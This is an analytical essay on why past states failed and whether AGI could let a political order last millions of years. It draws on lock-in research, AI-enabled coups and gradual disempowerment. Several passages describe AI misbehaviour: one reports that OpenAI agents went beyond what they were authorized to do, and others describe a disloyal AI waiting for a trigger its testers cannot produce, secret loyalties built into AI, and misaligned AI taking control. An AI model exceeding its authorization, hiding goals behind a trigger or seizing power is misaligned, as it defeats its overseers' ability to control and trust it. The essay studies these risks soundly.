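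In Rome, poor citizens first withdrew from the city in protest in 494 BCE. Over the next two centuries, the ruling families gave them their own officials (tribunes), abolished debt bondage and distributed conquered land. From 287 BCE, the common people's assembly could pass laws that bound everyone. England extended the vote in 1832 and 1867 and passed laws on working conditions. Alexander II freed Russia's serfs, although they had to pay for the land they received. The United States passed labour laws in the early twentieth century.

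Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable* reports that in all four societies, enough of the elite accepted losses, the reforms dealt with several grievances together, and the state could carry them out. All four had also gained territory in the preceding decades. Rome and England could send people to colonies, and foreign enemies gave rulers a reason to keep their subjects loyal. Emigration alone was not enough, since a larger share of the population left Ireland than England, yet Ireland had more unrest.

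Concessions explain less of England's stability than *Crises Averted* claims, and the government's ability to pay for police and soldiers probably explains more. The paper dates the end of the crisis to 1838 and the "passing" of the People's Charter, but the Chartists only published the Charter that year, and Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. The paper also counts the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to increase support for the poor, but the law was meant to cut spending and forced many poor people into workhouses.

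State finances may also have made Rome and England easier cases. Hoyer and colleagues find little sign of fiscal distress in Rome and call it a relatively minor factor in England. Because the index is a product, one small term should keep it low, and structural-demographic theory would not predict a revolution. But Goldstone's own index for England was fairly high until 1850. Russia's finances were worse, and its reforms postponed the crisis for the shortest time. An assassin killed Alexander in 1881, and revolution ended the monarchy in 1917.

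Four successes can't show that willing elites made the difference unless they are compared with failures. In two failed reforms, Wang Anshi's programme under the Song and the shogunate's land exchange of the 1840s, the people who would have lost most were able to block the change, which supports the emphasis on elites. The last Qing reforms show that concessions can also come too late.

### Are there regular cycles?

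In Turchin and Nefedov's version of the theory, growth leads to crisis, and war and disease then reduce the population and the number of elites, allowing growth to resume. If the cycles were regular, states should end at similar ages, but Chinese dynasties did not, and their lifespans fit a constant risk of ending at any age. The varied outcomes in the Crisis Database are a second problem for the theory. A crisis that kills a third of the population resets the cycle, while one that ends in a palace coup leaves most of the pressure in place, and nobody has found a way to predict which will happen.

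Hoyer and Turchin, who worked on both the database and the theory, reply that the theory was never meant to predict outcomes. They compare crises to a ginkgo leaf, whose narrow stem opens into a broad fan, because societies enter crises in similar ways, through hardship, elite rivalry and fiscal trouble, but leave them in many different ways. Hoyer told the Complexity Science Hub that the pressures are often predictable but the outcomes "are not predetermined".

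This reply is consistent with the database, but it abandons the idea that cycles are regular. If the length of each crisis and the damage it does vary unpredictably, the time until the next one will too, even if pressure always builds in the same way. Similarly, when Lawson and Oak added a moderate amount of randomness to their model, states still formed and broke up, but no longer at regular intervals.

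The claim about the stem also needs better evidence. Researchers would have to calculate the stress index for many societies, chosen without regard to whether a crisis followed, and see how often a high index came before one. The Qing study calculates the index carefully, but only for one dynasty that is known to have fallen.

Even a reliable way to predict crises would not show whether a political order would survive them. Goldstone found the same three pressures before the fall of the Ming in 1644 and suggested that they also contributed to the fall of the Qing. The Manchus who replaced the Ming kept the throne, the examinations and the Mandate of Heaven, whereas the revolutionaries of 1911 founded a republic. By then many educated Chinese knew of other forms of government and no longer thought the country needed an emperor, a change that the stress index doesn't measure.

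## Would AGI remove the historical causes of failure?

Most of the pressures that broke past states worked through people, such as disloyal soldiers and landowners who avoided tax. A few writers argue that AGI would let a government replace its soldiers and officials with machines, and that such a government could last millions of years.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the fullest case that AGI could make an institution last. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, they argue, it could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years. They say little about how likely this is. Earlier work was less detailed. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied partly on Riedel's informal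 notes, called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in*.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in means that some values or institutions are very unlikely to change for as long as civilization lasts. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in 2020 as a condition that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues define it by probability rather than impossibility, because it is unclear whether an AI built to dislike a change counts as able to make it. Under their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was very uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are realistic afterwards. They concede that this doesn't distinguish a dictator's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has deliberated for centuries.

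In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill treats lock-in as an extreme form of a more common effect, in which an early event shapes the future indefinitely. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after AGI, its government might keep changing, yet the distant future could still differ from the one China would have produced. Such an effect doesn't require any regime to survive. The comparison with past political orders concerns the narrower case in which an institution keeps both its goals and its power.

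No state in history has come close to lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that governments fell for reasons that AGI could remove: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion. They don't claim that this list is complete. If they are right, past instability is weak evidence about how stable an order run by AGI would be.

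### A world without outsiders

Foreign armies have ended many states, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Outsiders can also weaken a state by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. (They also cite Japan's rearmament after Perry's visit, though from an account that exaggerates how far the Japanese had given up guns.)

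A world government would have no outsiders. No such government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues think this is weak evidence against the possibility, because the technology to run one is recent. MacAskill suggests that one country could dominate the rest through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. His argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating. If two countries' capabilities both double every six months, a six-month lead always makes one twice as capable as the other. If growth speeds up until capabilities double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. The lead would matter much less if the second country could steal or copy the first one's work.

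MacAskill also describes ways to reach stability without a single government. Two powers could build military AI that enforces a treaty between them, provided each could check how the other's systems worked. Several powers could coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Past defensive advantages, such as castles, were temporary, but he thinks distant star systems might be permanently easier to defend.

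The main objection to relying on a world government is that it would turn foreign wars into civil wars, which Rome fought even when no neighbour could overthrow it. Removing foreign rivals therefore helps only if AGI also prevents rebellion. A government without rivals may also have less reason to treat its people well, since foreign threats were part of why early republican Rome and nineteenth-century England made concessions.

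### Rulers who never die

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. In extracts from the chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao died. His explanation, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, is that revolutions bring violent true believers to power, while an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who eventually outnumber the believers. He argues on Econlib (2010) that by the 1980s Soviet leaders were no longer ruthless enough to keep power.

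Caplan's theory also explains why he fears a world government. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it falls behind. But what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours considers this too high in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

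The Chinese case supports the weaker claim that a leader's death makes change possible. Mao's death did not determine what the change would be. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei says that Deng had to share authority with Chen Yun, who opposed economic liberalization and wanted to return to the 1950s system. An article in Good Authority gives broader evidence that successions matter, reporting that autocracies tend to become more democratic as they grow richer, but mainly in a new leader's early years.

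Anders Sandberg thinks ageing matters much less. He fitted a Cox model, the method Kokkonen and Sundell used for European monarchs, to data on political leaders. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), he said authoritarian leaders held power for about 12 years on average and would last only four years longer if they didn't age. A new dictator is at high risk of losing power until he has removed his rivals. The risk is then fairly low and rises slowly, partly because of age. Most dictators lose power to the people around them. Kokkonen and Sundell cite similar evidence from the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that most authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 left office by unconstitutional means, and that members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those exits.

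The two views imply very different risks of losing power. Caplan told 80,000 Hours, 65 years after Stalin's death, that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. That implies a risk of about 0.34% a year, roughly the risk for whole empires in Ciliberti's data. If ageless dictators lasted 16 years on average and their risk were constant, the chance of ruling for another 65 years would be under 2%.

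Averages can hide exceptional dictators like Stalin, though. A contributor to *Against immortality*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, worries that perhaps 2% of ageless dictators could hold a country for more than 1,000 years. They would raise the average reign by about 20 years, five times Sandberg's figure, but we couldn't tell from data on mortal rulers whether any would exist. Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that ageing isn't what usually removes a dictator, but it can't rule out the rare case that matters most for lock-in.

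Ageing may also matter more now than it did for much of the period he studied. Research by Jacob Nyrup shows that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders have stayed around 55 on average. Possible explanations include medical advances and better methods of keeping power.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on human immortality, because an AGI would not age, and nobody could assassinate one that had copies in many places. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would remove ideological differences but perhaps not rivalry, because each copy of a man who wants personal power might want that power for itself. Rivalry would be less likely if the copies all served a goal outside themselves, such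 as enforcing a constitution.

The problem of succession would also return in another form whenever the institution wanted better AI, because each model would have to judge its successor, which would probably be more capable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each system only slightly stronger than its testers and using many testers, or never improving the AI.

### New technology and changing values

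Finnveden and colleagues argue that new technologies change which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. These changes would stop at technological maturity, when a society has invented every major technology. They might stop mattering earlier. If one coalition had overwhelming power and could build any number of loyal AI systems, a new invention would be unlikely to help a weak faction overtake it.

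Nobody knows whether technological maturity is attainable or how a society would recognize it. Finnveden and colleagues count new methods of social organization as technology, so a mature society would have none of those left to discover either. Values can also change without any obvious invention. Christianity, for example, spread through the Roman Empire using the same roads, ships and books as its rivals.

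A more serious difficulty arises in a case Finnveden and colleagues consider, where an institution wants to stay in power, obey its population and avoid interfering with what people believe. If a new technology led the population to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. Lock-in therefore looks easier for a government indifferent to public opinion than for one that values freedom.

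A government could also forbid research, and even philosophy, to keep new ideas from appearing. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could last for millions of years on Earth because that would require no progress. The Tokugawa shogunate restricted foreign contact with some success until it met an outside power with better weapons. A stagnant world government would face no outside power unless it met aliens, but stagnation could leave it unable to escape when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

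### Soldiers and officials that cannot refuse

Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into those that succeed because soldiers or officials join in or stand aside, and those that succeed even though the regime's supporters resist. Loyal AI staff would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force would defeat the second.

They argue that the government could even afford to have one AI watch each person. By their rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slower rate, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after 20 years. They think much less surveillance would probably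 be enough, because the government would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping into space.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize power without the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. The head of a government or company could deploy AI that obeys only them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI that others later use, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

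This work also contains the strongest objection to the claim that AGI would end rebellion. Automation would protect a government against its subjects, but it would also let fewer conspirators carry out a coup from inside. A Roman usurper in 69 CE had to win over whole legions, whereas a plotter in an automated state might need only the passwords. The political order might survive such coups, as Rome's did for centuries, but only if each winner had a reason to preserve it.

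Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who would control the people who control AI. He explores a worst case in which a few companies, protected on national security grounds, absorb much of the world economy and can coerce whole countries by withholding their systems. Production and military power have always depended on large populations, which gave elites a reason to support public education and other reforms. Once AI and robots did the work, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and proposes competition policy as one defence.

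*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the state without a coup. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI gradually took over those roles, governments would have less reason to respond to citizens, and voting and protest would have less force. Even the people formally in charge might end up following AI advice they couldn't evaluate.

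Blanton and colleagues' work on premodern states that relied on ordinary taxpayers supports part of this argument. But being needed was never enough by itself to let people bargain. That also depended on whether they could move away, organize or fight. Russian landowners, for example, needed peasants' labour and used serfdom to keep them from leaving. Losing these means of bargaining would make life worse for citizens without making the state less stable, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is partly a reason to fear that an order after AGI could last.

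### Would AI staff be loyal?

All of this assumes that developers can solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it and that people currently know more about controlling other people than about controlling advanced AI. They expect that enough time and effort would produce AI more loyal than any human, because designers could leave out desires such as status, test each system in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts directly. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to take control rather than ordinary human politics to return.

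In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI, reported that agents built by OpenAI had gone well beyond what the company had authorized. Such incidents show that obedience can't be taken for granted, though they don't show that alignment is impossible. Past rulers also misjudged servants they thought were safe, as the late Tang emperors did with their eunuchs.

Storing an AI's original goals would be comparatively easy. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and use the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of error, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. The extra hardware needed per step to protect a long computation also grows slowly. With the simplest method, it only doubles when the computation goes from a million steps to a trillion.

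Preserving an AI's goals is harder than preserving its files, because the AI has to keep learning and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting an unchanged copy of the original AI for important decisions, resetting other systems often, and giving several copies the same evidence in different orders before they consider the same question. MacAskill compares restarting the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

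Votes among copies are much less useful when the copies make the same mistakes. If one case in a thousand contains an argument that would mislead every copy, adding more copies can't bring the error rate below 0.1%. Tests may miss such cases too. Finnveden and colleagues note that a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that is easy to recognize but that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. They hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would reveal such a plan, but they consider keeping AI loyal the least certain part of their argument.

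The institution could start without perfect loyalty. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Passing a million years would take 17 stages, and a government with a 90% chance of surviving each one would have about a 17% chance of surviving them all. Because each stage is twice as long as the last, keeping the chance at 90% requires the yearly risk to halve every time. AGI would have to make this possible, since past states showed no sign of becoming safer with age. A state with a constant risk of 0.4% a year would have only a 28% chance of surviving the 320-year stage.

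### Failures missing from the list

Removing the listed causes of failure is not enough if others remain. If states last 300 years on average and the listed causes account for nine-tenths of their risk of failure, removing all of them would raise the average to only 3,000 years. The list omits climatic shocks, but Finnveden and colleagues address them separately. An AI civilization would not depend on harvests, and it could run on nuclear or stored energy if volcanic dust blocked the Sun.

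They also expect AGI to make society so rich that security would be cheap. That would ease some kinds of fiscal strain, but past governments, including the Qing, often ran short of money even when their countries were wealthy. After AGI, a government might depend on a few companies for both revenue and computing power. If those companies could disable its services, as Carvalho fears, taxing them would be harder than taxing Song landowners. A government that owned its own machines would avoid this problem, but whoever ran it would hold even more power.

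Quarrels among rulers are a more serious omission. An AI can be loyal to a ruling council and still have no clear duty when half the council orders it to arrest the other half. Venice's limits on power worked because nobles could refuse to help a colleague who broke them, and machines that always obeyed would remove that check. Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer. Rivals could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise and give it control of the army, so that nobody could later go back on the deal. This might work well for disputes the rivals foresaw, but they would have to agree before any of them was strong enough to win outright, and trust the AI's judgment when the unexpected happened.

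Better forecasts would prevent some mistakes, as MacAskill argues, but an institution built to resist change would also preserve any mistake in its founding goals, much as the Ming kept their founder's low tax quotas. Carvalho quotes Edmund Burke's warning that a state "without the means of some change" can't preserve itself. When AI judges can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is imperfect but not catastrophic, though the institution would have to know which options those were. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a single hack could do worldwide damage if every government service ran on similar systems. When the Qing fell behind, Chinese reformers could study and copy foreign institutions, but a world government that made a comparable mistake would have no foreign example to learn from.

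## What a few past cases can support about a civilization after AGI

People draw opposite conclusions from history about whether an order could last after AGI. Finnveden and colleagues use past states to identify causes of failure that AGI might remove, while Kemp's remark that all states have eventually ended suggests the next one will too. Both arguments extrapolate from past cases to a kind of society that has never existed.

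### What survivors can't show

Egypt and Venice are famous partly because they lasted. Political scientists call it selection on the dependent variable when a researcher picks cases because they had the outcome to be explained. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains the problem with seven imaginary countries, A to G. Someone who studies only A and B, the two that grew fastest, can find out what they have in common, but not whether the other five have it too. If they do, it probably isn't why A and B grew faster.

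Geddes found that developing countries that repressed workers more grew slightly more slowly from 1960 to 1982. Many scholars had argued that repression helped poor countries grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all repressed workers during their booms. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or under complete control) and compared the scores with growth. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the developing world.

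Geddes also retested part of Theda Skocpol's work on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol argued that foreign military pressure leads to revolution where landowners are independent of the state and peasant villages run their own affairs. Geddes found nine Spanish-American countries that met both conditions. In seven cases, one of these countries lost a war, was invaded or lost territory, and had no revolution in the next 20 years. Only Bolivia's defeat in 1935 was followed by a revolution within that time, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. These results cast doubt on a link that seemed clear in Skocpol's three cases, though Geddes doesn't call them a refutation because she didn't choose the countries at random.

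Explanations of Venice's stability face the same difficulty. Most self-governing cities of northern Italy also gave their chief magistrate, the *podestà*, a term of a year or less, but by 1400 most had come under the rule of a lord. Similarly, some kings of Akkad, in Mesopotamia, claimed to be gods, as Egypt's kings did, but their empire lasted less than two centuries. Suppose 180 out of 200 city republics rotated their offices, and 5% of republics lasted 500 years whether or not they rotated offices. Nine of the ten survivors would have done so, and a historian who studied only those ten might think rotation had saved them.

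*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, warns of a related problem it calls "complexification based on extreme cases". A political order that lasted a thousand years probably had several unusual advantages and some luck, and a historian who knows it well can make each of them look necessary for its survival.

Geddes still values such studies for suggesting causes and showing how events unfolded. They can also explain differences among the chosen cases, so the contrast between Rome's two halves is useful. Kokkonen and Sundell's study of European monarchs is better evidence because it includes many kings whom rivals overthrew.

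### Few cases, and related ones

Five cases would be too few to generalize from even if they were a random sample. If all five orders examined here shared a feature, as many as 45% of long-lived orders could still lack it. At that rate, five random cases would all have the feature about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The five cases are not independent either. Venice began as an outpost of the Byzantine Empire, Japan took its writing and much of its political theory from China, and Rome ended Egypt's order by annexing the country. Western industrial powers forced treaties on both China and Japan between 1842 and 1858, so two of the five endings partly share a cause.

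All five were agrarian or early commercial societies in which technology changed slowly. The larger dataset used by Scheffer and colleagues is also premodern. According to the University of Exeter's report on their study, some possible causes of ageing in states, such as environmental degradation and growing inequity, are still present today. That is a reason to compare premodern states with modern ones, but a weaker reason to compare them with a society whose food, army and administration no longer depend on human labour.

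Years may be the wrong unit for measuring how long a political order lasts after AGI. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could think much faster than people. If wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, people would see much more turmoil in a single year. If political events happened 100 times as fast, a mean lifespan of 220 years would shrink to 2.2 years. Finnveden and colleagues expect the danger of such turmoil to push leaders to invest in stability soon after AGI arrives, if only to keep their power and stay alive.

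A forecast also depends on what one compares the future order with, and past lifespans don't show which comparison is right. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. If the risk of ending is constant over time, an order with the average lifespan of a Chinese dynasty, 98 years, has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of reaching 1,000 years. The chance is about 1% using the average for a large early empire, 220 years, and 99.9% using the typical lifespan of a mammal species, around a million years.

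### How much risk AGI would have to remove

If its hazard is constant, an order has an even chance of lasting T years when

exp(−T/m) = 0.5, or m = T / ln 2

where m is its mean lifespan. For a million years, m must be about 1.44 million years. Starting from 220 years, that requires removing about 99.985% of the hazard.

| Hazard removed | Mean lifespan, years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
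|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 90% | 2,200 | 63% | 1% | Almost none |
| 99% | 22,000 | 96% | 63% | Almost none |
| 99.9% | 220,000 | 99.5% | 96% | 1% |
| 99.985% | 1.44 million | 99.9% | 99.3% | 50% |

A government that cut the historical risk of failure by 99% would be far more stable than any known state, but it would still have almost no chance of lasting a million years.

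The remaining risk might also come from causes that have never ended a recorded state. For a civilization to have an even chance of lasting a million years, such causes could end states at no more than about 1/6,500 of the historical rate. Causes that rare would have only a 6 or 7% chance of ending even one of the 440 or so states in MOROS. Even if AGI prevented every cause of failure in the dataset, unseen causes could still end states at up to 0.7% of the historical rate (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that limit, the mean lifespan would be about 32,000 years.

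Finnveden and colleagues, however, propose a change in kind. If AI officials were as loyal as they expect, the historical rate would not apply. To find out whether they are right, we would have to study AI systems and work out how an institution that relied on them could fail, because data on past states can't answer the question.

There is also an argument that a long record of failed orders might not matter. If a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each century, it will eventually enter one, however many unstable orders come first. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability reaches 63% after 100,000 years. But the argument assumes that a truly stable state is possible and that civilization survives all the earlier failures.

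### No conqueror, but nobody to rebuild

A worldwide political order couldn't be conquered from outside, but it also couldn't get outside help to rebuild. When past states collapsed, the damage was local. Thebes still had a working government when northern Egypt didn't, and Constantinople still had a treasury and a fleet after the western Roman court fell. If a single worldwide system failed everywhere at once, there might be no working government left to lead the rebuilding.

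The two differences could cancel out. An order that people restore after 90% of breakdowns lasts, on average, ten times as long as the states that make it up. A world order with a tenth of the usual risk of breakdown but no chance of restoration would last just as long on average.

Restoring a fallen government might be easier in some ways after AGI. Egypt's provincial clerks had to train their successors in person, whereas a digital archive could store every law, design and procedure in many places. People with their own machines and power supplies might use it to rebuild, and distant settlements in space could provide the outsiders that a single planet lacks. But a faction in a failing world government, unlike a governor in the Old Kingdom, might also have weapons that could kill most of the population.

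### Confucianism as an example of lock-in

Some of the best evidence for long persistence concerns values rather than governments. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. His main example is China before the Qin conquest, during the Hundred Schools of Thought period. Confucians competed with Mohists, who taught equal concern for everyone, and with Legalists, who favoured harsh punishments and a strong state. The Qin adopted Legalist ideas and burned their rivals' books, but their dynasty soon fell, and the Han made Confucianism the official philosophy. MacAskill argues that China's values had become hard to change by the Song dynasty. He thinks the world's values are now open to change in a similar way, but that AGI could fix them in place for millions of years.

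In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill dates the Confucian victory later than the traditional account does. He follows the historian Liang Cai, who found that Emperor Wu, the supposed founder of the official doctrine, employed only six Confucian officials in half a century. Twelve Confucians reached leading positions in the 25 years of Emperor Xuan's reign, which began in 74 BCE. Confucianism therefore took more than a century after the fall of the Qin to prevail, and no single decision seems to have locked it in. The Qin deliberately attempted lock-in after conquering all their rivals, but failed within 15 years.

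Studying only the cases that survived is a problem here too. MacAskill notes that, besides the Confucians, the Mohists were arguably the only group with an organized school, and they disappeared. A study of Confucianism alone might have credited its survival to its teachers and students. MacAskill is also cautious about other evidence of persistence. After commissioning a review of the research, he left some striking claims about the long-term harm of slavery out of the book.

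Confucianism also changed while keeping its name. Buddhism competed with it for influence at court for centuries after the Han fell. In the twelfth century, the philosopher Zhu Xi responded with a theory of the universe that Confucius had never taught, and his commentaries later became the standard for the examinations.

How complete the lock-in looks also depends on when the account ends. In a video based on the book, A Happier World calls Confucianism "a great example of value lock-in" but adds that the Communists suppressed it after 1949 and that it is now reviving. Geddes describes a similar problem in Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile. The study ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Hirschman concluded that the country would learn to control inflation, but later figures showed no sign that it had.

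Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill gives technology too much credit and institutions too little. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire could impose one doctrine, and by MacAskill's account most lasting victories of one set of values followed conquest. Schliesser adds that writing, which MacAskill says let ideas last for thousands of years, also greatly increased their variety. The point about empire explains well why China's early diversity ended, but it hardly answers MacAskill's worry, because a world government would be the largest empire in history.

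The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world. In the other, nobody is in charge, but competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson doubts that immortality is enough to produce the first. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and software also "rots" over time. He thinks a takeover would need one AI to improve itself extremely quickly, which he considers unlikely.

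Firms and nations are weak comparisons, because their values change largely as new people join, and an institution run by copies of one AI could avoid that. Software is a better comparison, because a stored program doesn't decay but stops working properly as the systems around it change. An AI restored from its original copy would likewise have its old goals but might no longer understand the world.

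### A lasting order could be the catastrophe

The survival of a government matters less than the safety of the civilization it governs. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord uses "existential security" to mean that existential risk is low and stays low. Existential risk is the risk of anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia. Even a constant risk of 1% per century is too high, since a catastrophe would come after 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

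A civilization could be existentially secure without a lasting regime. Its constitution could change every few decades, provided that the changes did no permanent damage. China's written language and classics outlived every dynasty and then the emperorship itself. Because civilizations usually survived the fall of their states, the historical hazard rate for states is weak evidence about existential risk.

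A regime that lasted a million years could be an existential catastrophe if it were cruel. Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be one, but think some things might be worth making permanent, such as basic human rights. They tentatively favour institutions that resist change except from approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill similarly argues that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

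Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries might itself impose lasting values on the world. In Venice, the Great Council was able to curb the Council of Ten in 1582 because it still controlled elections. A global institution would need a comparable check, and AI that enforced the institution's rules without question could make such a check very hard to use.

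In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover, but isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy after AGI and delaying other events that could commit civilization to one path.

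### Which lessons might transfer

Historical lessons that depend on conflicts of interest are more likely to apply after AGI than those that depend on harvests, horses or the need for human labour.

| Lesson | Might it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on power last when powerful people gain from upholding them | Fairly well | Any group that shares control has this problem, though obedient machines could remove the threat of refusal |
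| Disputed successions cause conflict | Fairly well | An institution would still have to replace its leaders or its AI systems |
| People can restore an order after a breakdown | Partly | Records would survive more easily, but a worldwide failure might leave nobody to use them |
| Isolation works until conditions change | Partly | No foreign fleet would arrive, but an unexpected invention or disaster could |
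| Governments that can't raise revenue fail | Partly | They would still need energy and computing power, though probably not a large payroll |
| Surplus elites destabilize states | Poorly | A ruler with AI soldiers and officials would depend much less on elites |
| Plains and steppe frontiers favour reunification | Hardly at all | The effect came from the difficulty of moving armies and from the threat of mounted raiders |
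| A state's yearly risk of ending is 0.3% to 0.5% | Hardly at all | The rate reflects premodern weapons, communications and economies |

Some of the lessons most likely to transfer have the weakest support. The argument about limits on power relies heavily on Venice, while the estimate of yearly risk comes from hundreds of states. Succession is the main exception, because Kokkonen and Sundell could compare many monarchs under different succession rules. Even so, the problem of succession transfers better than primogeniture does as a solution, because primogeniture relied on heirs who were young enough to wait, and a new AI model might be ready to replace the old one within months.
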